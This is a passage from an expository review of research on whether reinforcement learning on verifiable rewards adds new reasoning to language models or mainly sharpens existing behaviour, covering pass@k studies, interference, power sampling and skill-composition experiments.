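The product of the two gradients is large and positive when the same weights raise both probabilities. Each puzzle rule follows the same pattern, pairing an obstacle with its usual tool and a second tool to try when the first fails. A model that has learned this pattern from thousands of examples may use the same weights to apply it to every obstacle. Rewarding a win with the hammer on the chest would then also make the model more likely to try the second tool on other obstacles. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues propose this account, which would also explain why runs learned either all nine rules or none, but they have not yet looked inside the models to confirm it.

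It therefore matters whether successes are counted for that rule alone or for the general skill. The run had no successful groups on that rule, so the learned behaviour looks like discovery from nothing, but it had collected many successes on other rules that used the same skill. A behaviour that is out of reach under a narrow description can still be within reach as an instance of something the model already does elsewhere.

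Sharing weights between tasks can also slow learning. Schaul and colleagues studied tasks in which two situations call for different actions, and learning one pushes the shared weights in the opposite direction from learning the other. Progress on one task then makes the correct action on the other rarer, so its slow growth has to start from a lower rate. Among the runs that began with low performance, 20% passed through an extremely flat plateau. Giving each task its own weights removed the problem, and so did supervised training.

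When tasks require the same skills, by contrast, training on easy ones can raise the success rate on hard ones. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a small transformer that can already carry out each step and has to learn to perform the steps in order. They prove that beyond a critical length the initial gradient becomes exponentially small, so training on long problems alone makes no meaningful progress. When the training data mixes lengths, the model learns the short problems first, and what it learns from them helps it start solving slightly longer ones. The same happened when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a gradual range of difficulties, the model improved steadily from short numbers to long ones. With large gaps in difficulty, its success rate on the harder problems stayed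 flat for long periods, then either rose suddenly or never improved.

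## Evidence that RL mainly makes existing behaviour more likely

Researchers can sample a real language model many times before and after RL and compare which problems each version ever solves, although they can't set a behaviour's starting rate as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did in their puzzles. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts, but if RL adds solutions, the trained model should keep its lead.

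### Where the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, the base models had only been pretrained: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions were publicly released, mostly by SimpleRLZoo, a project that had applied GRPO to school and competition problems. In programming, the starting models already had instruction tuning or other further training, because open projects seldom get good results there from a purely pretrained model.

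Both versions of each model answered the same prompts at a temperature of 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They had 128 attempts per problem on most mathematical benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of contest problems, AIME24 and AMC23. The prompts contained no worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage because they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them.

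On every mathematical benchmark, the RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9% at pass@128. The pattern was the same for programming and visual problems.

Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves to follow the change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

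| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gain with one attempt is large, and the loss with 256 attempts is small at first, at less than one percentage point after 150 updates. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in this set-up, and Reinforce++ finished slightly above the base model on both sets of problems, at 67.7% and 69.7%. The fall in coverage therefore looks like a tendency that grows with training and may barely appear in a short run.

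Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing averages, because an RL model could solve fewer problems overall and still solve some that its base model didn't. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including only one that the base model didn't solve.

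Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these results, namely that all the reasoning paths of the RL models already lie within what the base models produce. Their direct evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

For two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues drew 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the RL model, and computed the base model's perplexity on each. The RL model's answers had perplexities in the low part of the range, so they were among the most probable, token for token, under the base model.

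Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is also a poor measure here because it averages over tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer's perplexity is 1.11. If one decisive token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the base model would almost never write that token. Low perplexity shows that RL answers read like the base model's own, but it can't rule out a rare step in the middle. The repeated sampling is much better evidence.

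The result was different for distillation, which is supervised training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as one of the RL models did, and was trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Unlike an RL model, it did not have to find these solutions itself.

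### Lucky answers and correct reasoning

In mathematics, automatic checks usually cover only the final answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of the base models' successes that appear only after many attempts could still be lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) base their objection on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts a sample as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are both correct. They applied both measures to the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as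 Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result matters more because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Some of the base model's correct answers come from clearly faulty reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put the centre in the wrong place and still arrived at the right answer, 480. In another, about a tetrahedron, it set up a wrong formula for the volume, wrote that the result followed "after calculating the values", and gave the correct number without having calculated anything.

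The RL model had an advantage on only some benchmarks. On two easier ones, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found correct reasoning within a few attempts, so RL had little room to improve on it. On Minerva, where the base model had clearly led in the earlier comparison, RL brought no improvement even on the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suspect that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's physics questions.

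They also argue that rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. The argument has the same form as Rad and colleagues' result on checkers that make errors, because the answer check is an imperfect test of the reasoning. As long as correct reasoning ends in the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, training favours correct reasoning on average, even though the check covers only the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers. The argument also requires the base model to produce some correct reasoning already. It describes how training increases a small share of correct reasoning, which is sharpening applied to reasoning instead of answers. It therefore fits the view of Yue and colleagues better than the dispute suggests.

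Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of lucky answers and checked some solutions by hand. They looked at the hardest problems that a model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed the problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model had sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 remaining problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6.

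Readers can disagree about whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions to AIME24 problems as examples of correct reasoning. One calculates how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one number from the other, so its final answer of 73 is right. The method is valid, so whether the solution counts as sound depends on how strictly the reader judges the arithmetic.

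Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge because there were too many solutions for people to read. It checked each solution three times, and they report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. They note that if its errors were independent, the probability of a flawed solution passing all three checks would be the cube of the probability of it passing one. But a judge that misses a certain kind of mistake once will probably miss it again. They also instructed the judge to treat missing steps as errors, so a base model that writes short, informal solutions may fail because of its style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which supports the judge's verdicts on those cases but doesn't establish its error rate on each model's solutions.

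Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, since a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be one. The base models overtook the RL-trained models on programming problems too, so lucky answers can't explain the whole pattern. However, the starting models for code had already received instruction tuning or distillation, and results differ between benchmarks. Wen and colleagues point to the AceReason-Nemotron models, whose developers reported that RL produced a lasting gain on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

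One group also checked a 7-billion-parameter model by hand, while the other checked a 32-billion-parameter model by machine, so neither result refutes the other. Pass@k probably overstates the lead of base models on hard contest problems, and they may have no lead on AIME 2025. Mathematicians could settle much of the dispute by grading a random sample of correct answers from the base and RL-trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

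### Solutions kept, gained and lost

RL can change which problems a model solves without changing how many it solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as kept if both versions solved it at least once, as gained if only the RL version did, and as lost if only the starting model did. They used 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem for most models, far more than earlier comparisons, and tested logic puzzles, factual questions and code as well as mathematics.

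| Model after RL | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some problems would be gained or lost even without training, because a problem that a model solves once in 5,000 attempts may be solved in one batch of samples and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The 175 losses and 48 gains of ProRL-1.5B-v2 are far too uneven to be explained by chance, while the Phi-4 model's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be.

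A second measurement, which doesn't depend on whether a rare success happened to appear, suggests that the changes in ProRL are real. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ProRL and its starting model on solutions written by two stronger models, where lower perplexity means better prediction. On AIME24 problems that ProRL no longer solved, perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On olympiad problems that it newly solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

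The largest improvements came on problems that both ProRL and its starting model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both solved every problem. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded in 28% of single attempts and the starting model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. The graph-colouring result is more convincing because a colouring has to satisfy every constraint at once, whereas a wrong calculation can easily give the right number of legs.

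ProRL kept its lead on three puzzle tasks up to the largest budget tested, and 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics. Its developers trained it for an unusually long time on varied tasks, and they report wider gains than Wu and colleagues found.

Wu and colleagues also compared RL with supervised training by applying each to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same collection of problems. Supervised training lost no coverage overall on any of six benchmarks, whereas RL lost some on four. On Minerva, RL solved 41% of problems with one attempt and supervised training solved 36%. With 256 attempts, supervised training solved 67%, the base model 63% and RL 55%. This comparison is fairer than the one between public distilled and RL models, which differ in their training problems as well as their method.

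### Why some solutions disappear

Practice on one problem can make a model less likely to produce the solution to another, because the model uses the same weights for both. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, these shared weights help instead, by letting a model learn a rule it has not practised.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for such interference in two Qwen2.5-Math models and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected correct solutions from each base model before training, then tracked the probability of those solutions under the model during RL. The solutions became steadily less likely while accuracy with one attempt rose. After about 300 updates, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell below the base model's. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference went with a larger loss of coverage. Some third change in training could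 explain this correlation, but the shared weights provide a plausible mechanism.

Interference does more harm because problems contribute unequally to training. Likely solutions receive most of the reinforcement, and updates from easier problems can make rare solutions to hard problems even less likely, with no update to counteract this. Negative advantages can make this worse, because when an update lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the freed probability tends to go to whatever was already most likely, right or wrong.

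Nguyen and colleagues studied the Qwen2.5-Math models, which can solve a problem either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language worked better at first, so RL made it more common, and code gradually disappeared. Code had been the more accurate method on Minerva, so the model's coverage there fell.

In their results, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered coverage at 256 or 1,024 attempts in 10 of them. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and the Llama model on Minerva. A modified recipe that skips problems the model already solves reliably avoided much of the drop in coverage, so RL on language models doesn't inevitably reduce coverage.

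A KL penalty does little to protect the base model's rare solutions, even though it discourages any move away from the base model. The divergence is an average over the current policy's outputs, so solutions that no longer appear there barely affect it. If the policy drops a set of solutions that made up 1% of the base model's output and leaves everything else in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.01. This fits an experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which a small KL penalty left accuracy with one attempt about the same and made coverage at 128 attempts much worse.

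Reduced variety in the wording doesn't explain the loss either. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is more widely spread, for both the next token and the final answer. In ProRL, the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the answers became less varied even though the wording became more varied. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL model until its token entropy matched the base model's. It solved slightly more problems than before, but with many attempts it still solved fewer than the base model.

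### Reaching RL's scores without RL

If RL mostly sharpens a base model's distribution, then sharpening that distribution directly should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing how they sampled from a base model, without any training or reward. They aimed to sample from the power distribution, in which the probability of a whole answer $y$ is proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

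Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has one continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and the second has three, with a total probability of 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives the first opening a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the first is more likely. At the corresponding low temperature, the weights are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the second is more likely. The power distribution thus favours openings that lead to one likely continuation over those that lead to many unlikely ones.

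Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Write a stretch of text, then pick a random position in what exists so far.
2. Discard everything after that position and write a new continuation.
3. Accept the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

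where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. After several such rounds, the program extends the text by another block and repeats the process. With enough rounds, the results follow the power distribution, though nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

Karan and Du report that their method's single-answer scores were close to GRPO's on MATH500, which resembles the data used for RL, and higher on HumanEval, a set of programming problems released with Codex. Its answers also stayed varied, so it did much better than GRPO when given several attempts. However, it needs a lot of extra computation for each answer, which RL avoids by training the model once.

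The similar scores show that much of the single-attempt gain on these benchmarks can come from abilities the base model already has. They don't prove that RL works by the same process, since different processes can produce the same score. The method has no access to correct answers, so it works only where the base model's likely answers tend to be right.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how RL changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on all stages of an RL run so that they could follow the same features throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, RL substantially changed only about ten features. Those that grew stronger were related to step breaks, arithmetic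 signs and the markers around mathematical expressions, while those that weakened were related more to the content of the problem.

Du and colleagues then artificially strengthened these features in the starting model. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the 17.5% reached after RL. When they counted correct answers regardless of format, accuracy changed much less in both cases. Much of the apparent improvement in this run therefore came from presenting answers in a form the automatic checker could find. Papers that report only single-attempt accuracy, and count only answers in the required format, may overstate how much RL has improved reasoning.

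In a related test, they collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When they sampled the model from before RL 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. However, this was an easy test because the starting model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so for most of them RL had turned an occasional success into a regular one. Problems that the starting model solves once in 10,000 attempts would have been more informative.

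When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy measured without regard to formatting rose from 30% to 41%. Formatting had improved first and reasoning more slowly, so a short experiment will mostly measure gains in formatting.

Results from spurious rewards are also hard to explain if RL teaches new mathematics. Shao and colleagues improved models' reasoning scores with rewards unrelated to correctness, even random ones. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from tendencies the model already had. A shift between code and ordinary language, like the one Nguyen and colleagues observed, can change a score without adding knowledge. Correct rewards may still achieve more than random ones, but a higher score after RL is weak evidence of new ability unless the experiment includes a control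 with spurious rewards.

Reasoning models stand out from their predecessors because they often stop, notice a mistake and try another approach. This behaviour also appears before RL, although some developers took it to be a product of RL. Yue and colleagues cite three studies that found it in base models, and their own samples contain an example. In the problem about the 900 residents, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B first arrived at a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Yue and colleagues picked this solution by hand from 2,048 samples, so it shows that the behaviour exists in the base model but is little evidence of how common it is.

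### How far these findings extend

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used some version of Qwen2.5. Wen and colleagues say that researchers favour small and medium-sized models because RL is expensive. The tasks are mostly school and competition mathematics and short programs, which pretraining data cover well. A base model already has many partial or complete solutions to draw on in these areas, so RL can improve performance by making those solutions more likely, and few new ones remain to be found. Most of ProRL's gains came from outside mathematics, which is consistent with this explanation.

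The training budgets were modest as well. The longest GRPO run that Yue and colleagues list had 450 updates, each with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 460,000 rollouts in total. With 2,000 training problems, that is about 230 attempts per problem. The test then gave the base model 256 attempts at each problem. If the base model solved a training problem once in 1,000 attempts, training at that rate would have produced an average of 0.23 successes on it, and usually none. The run therefore had little chance to learn such a problem directly and would have had to rely on transfer from others. It added few solutions that the base model could not reach in 256 samples, which is close to what its budget alone would predict. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model.

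## Evidence that RL builds new behaviour by combining old skills

When researchers sampled open models repeatedly, they found that RL mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, at least in mathematics and short programs. Other groups have built tasks on which the base model can produce every part of a solution but almost never combines the parts. On some of these tasks, RL produced solutions that the base model didn't reach in a thousand attempts. RL seems to build these solutions in stages, by making short combinations reliable until longer ones occur often enough to earn reward.

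### How rewarding short chains brings long ones within reach

Suppose a task needs five particular steps in a row, and a model takes the right step with probability 1/10 each time. It will get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose training starts with tasks that need only the first step, then adds one step at a time until tasks need all five. If the model masters each stage before the next begins, only one step is uncertain at any time. The first success at each stage then takes about 10 attempts, or about 50 across all five stages.

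Learning a chain of steps in stages is cumulative selection, in which each round of selection starts from what the previous round kept. Making a step reliable takes more than one success, but the saving is just as large when the training needed for that is counted. In the two-outcome model of how a rare success grows, raising a success rate from 10% to 90% takes about 27 units of training time. Five stages take about 140 units, slightly more than five times as long, because each later stage starts slightly below 10%. Raising the success rate of the complete chain from 1 in 100,000 to 90% takes about 100,000 units.

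Training in stages reduces the number of attempts needed only if the tasks reward each partial chain, and each rewarded chain is the beginning of a full solution rather than a dead end that happens to score well. The model also has to master each stage before the next one starts, and keep the earlier steps while it learns the later ones. If the first four steps each succeed only half the time, the full chain succeeds once in 160 attempts, instead of once in 10 if the model had mastered those steps.

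Practice on short chains can also make a model less likely to try longer ones. A model rewarded for stopping after two steps may try a third step once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10, so that stage takes 100 times as long to produce a success. This is a realistic risk because Yue and colleagues measured a loss of coverage during RL.

Developers can schedule the stages as a curriculum, but a training set that mixes short and long problems can have the same effect, as it did when Huang, Wen and colleagues trained a model to multiply.

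### Learning to nest functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or dropping repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

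The model first had to learn each function separately. Yuan and colleagues showed it a function's code, asked it to work out the output for a given input, and kept only the correct solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions with the code removed from the prompt, so that it had to remember what the function does. Supervised training on a model's own correct solutions is called rejection fine-tuning.

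In the next phase, the model saw only the functions' names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and RL rewarded it for producing the correct final string. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, using one for this training and the other for testing. The test problems nested up to eight functions, while the training problems nested at most two.

A model trained with RL only on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on those, but stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. When RL included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Repeated rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs improved accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point. The RL model had therefore learned something general about nesting, which it applied to functions that the RL phase had never combined.

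With more attempts per problem, the model from before RL caught up with the RL model on problems with one or two functions, as the base models of Yue and colleagues had. On problems with five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested tasks the base model already did well on when given many attempts.

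Yuan and colleagues found that RL also changed the kinds of errors the model made. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify its answers to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and worked out only one function. After RL on two-function problems, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures came from misapplying a single function. Even with perfect nesting, a model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time would solve only about 73% of these problems.

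Part of the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the string functions and simple two-number Countdown problems solved 17% of three-number problems. RL on nested string functions, without any Countdown problems, raised this to 35%, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. RL on nested string functions didn't help a model that hadn't learned the two-number problems. The 17% starting rate means the model was already combining numbers fairly often, so the result is clearer evidence of transfer than of discovery.

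Deeper nesting also makes a problem longer, so the gains at greater depth may reflect both an ability to combine skills and an ability to handle longer problems. *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* warns that researchers often confuse the two. The tests on pairs of functions are better evidence of combining skills, because they were no longer than the training problems and used functions that had been left out of RL.

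*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this kind of learning. It used RL to train a model on chains of three to five calculations in a finite number system, each of which the model could already do separately. RL extended the model's skill to these chains when earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement when it had included none.

Cumulative selection could explain both outcomes. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, which their model sometimes solved, while *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more. A model with no practice in chaining may never have earned a reward on those longer chains. A direct test would start RL on two-part chains in the finite number system and then lengthen them.

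### Shortcuts in a language with known rules

Nobody knows every pattern in Llama's pretraining data, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they had written. The language has 20 symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of one to three longer strings. Each string belongs to only one symbol, so a model can also contract it back without ambiguity.

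If a expands to bc, b to dff, and c to ae, then the word dffae contracts to bae, then to bc, and then to a. The model was pretrained on random sequences of such single steps in both directions. In the RL task, it received a long word and had to contract it to the single symbol it had been expanded from.

Each answer was limited to 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, a model can solve a problem one step at a time within this limit. Level 2 requires one step more than the limit allows, and each further level adds another, so a model has to find shortcuts to solve problems above level 1. A macro contraction performs successive steps at once, such as rewriting bae directly as a, and a parallel contraction performs independent steps together, such as rewriting dffae as bc. The pretraining data contained neither kind of shortcut. RL used problems from levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level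 5.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, the model solved problems even at the two hardest levels with 16 attempts per problem. Macro contractions became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most macro contractions followed patterns from earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing shortcuts rather than finding new ones by luck.

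The shortcuts appeared in the order expected from cumulative selection. Training first made single steps more reliable, and these alone could earn reward on the easier problems. Combined steps then became useful because they brought problems that had been just over the limit within it.

In this language, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on logic circuits. The model had to simplify a circuit by removing its gates one at a time or several at once. Meaningless tokens stood for the gate types, and variable names changed from problem to problem. The model first learned to remove single gates through supervised training. The supervised training data included none of the combined steps that the researchers later analysed.

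Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit but hardly any of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts after RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four combined steps in test circuits that allowed them. The sign ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

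| Combined step | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

Because the variable names kept changing, the model can't have memorised these steps as strings. It also applied one step that training never required, but that step works for the same reason as the two it practised, which is that part of the expression always has the same value and can be dropped. The model never used the last step, which works for a different reason. In this test, the skill spread only to steps similar to those RL had rewarded.

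### Why comparing successes with failures helps

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained their small model with rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems and the same number of rollouts as in RL. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first, then levelled off while the RL-trained model kept improving, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems. The fine-tuned model tried shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules of the language.

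A rollout with an invalid step could still earn reward if it reached the correct final symbol by luck, because the checker looked only at the format and the final symbol. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole successful rollout, including the invalid step. GRPO's update also depends on how common that step is among the failed rollouts on the same problem.

Take a group of $G$ rollouts, of which $n$ succeed. Some feature, such as a particular invalid step, occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain it gives

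$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The sign depends only on the bracket, which is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed. If an invalid step occurs in one success and both failures, the result is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages the step. If a valid shortcut occurs in both successes and neither failure, the result is +2. GRPO doesn't identify which step caused a success, but the effects of useless steps tend to cancel out because those steps also occur in failures.

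With unlimited samples, this advantage disappears. For a success rate $J$, Abdulsalam and colleagues show that

$$\nabla_\theta J = P(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid R=1\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout and $R$ is its reward, either 0 or 1. The expectation on the right is the direction of one small update of rejection fine-tuning on fresh successes, so both methods point the same way. An invalid step that is rarer among successes than among rollouts in general becomes less likely under either method. The difference arises because a real run has few successes and imitates them repeatedly, along with whatever accidental steps they contain.

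Rejection fine-tuning lacks the factor $P(R=1)$, which is the extra factor of $p$ that slows RL in the growth equation. This helps explain why rejection fine-tuning starts fast.

### How much the base model has to know already

Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions over expansions, and found that the model reliably developed shortcuts under RL only when this weighting was high enough. For a word that allowed three expansions and one contraction, an even weighting gave the contraction a one in four chance of being chosen, and the standard weighting of 4 gave it a four in seven chance.

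Higher weightings make contractions more frequent and also make several in a row more likely. To separate the two effects, the researchers prepared data with as many contractions as a weighting of 2 would give, but fewer in a row. The model trained on this data did about as badly under RL as one with an even weighting. The base model therefore needed practice with consecutive contractions, because knowing the individual rules wasn't enough for RL to compress them.

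In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled pretraining in a similar way for arithmetic word problems. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated problems with 2 to 10 operations. A program checked every step as well as the final result, so a correct result reached through wrong steps didn't count.

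On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised accuracy when the model had one attempt but never when it had 128, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14-operation problems raised success within 128 attempts on both groups, by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably.

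The researchers also tested how much pretraining data from a setting models need before RL can extend longer reasoning to it. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it. With 1%, they succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations.

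One percent of a 10-billion-token corpus can amount to 100 million tokens of exposure. The threshold also applies to a single RL budget of 200,000 samples. A longer run might need less exposure, as it did in the key-and-hammer puzzles.

Supervised training can supply the missing exposure later. Zhang and colleagues used part of a fixed computing budget for next-token prediction on the 11-to-14-operation problems before RL, and this combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer raised single-attempt accuracy on those hardest problems by another 4 to 5%.

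### Longer training where the base model failed

The experiments on puzzles and word problems used small models or narrow tasks. ProRL (2025), the long-trained model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, is a more general reasoning model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL improved most clearly where its base model had been weak, for example on puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns. However, Wu and colleagues counted more losses than gains overall.

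Training for longer soon brings little further improvement. *BroRL* (2025) continued ProRL's training and measured an average mathematics score of 62.08 after 225 more updates and 62.02 after 535. Drawing more rollouts per prompt raised the average programming score by 1.48 points, compared with 0.74 for longer training alone. These are benchmark averages, so we can't tell from them whether the model solved problems it previously couldn't solve.

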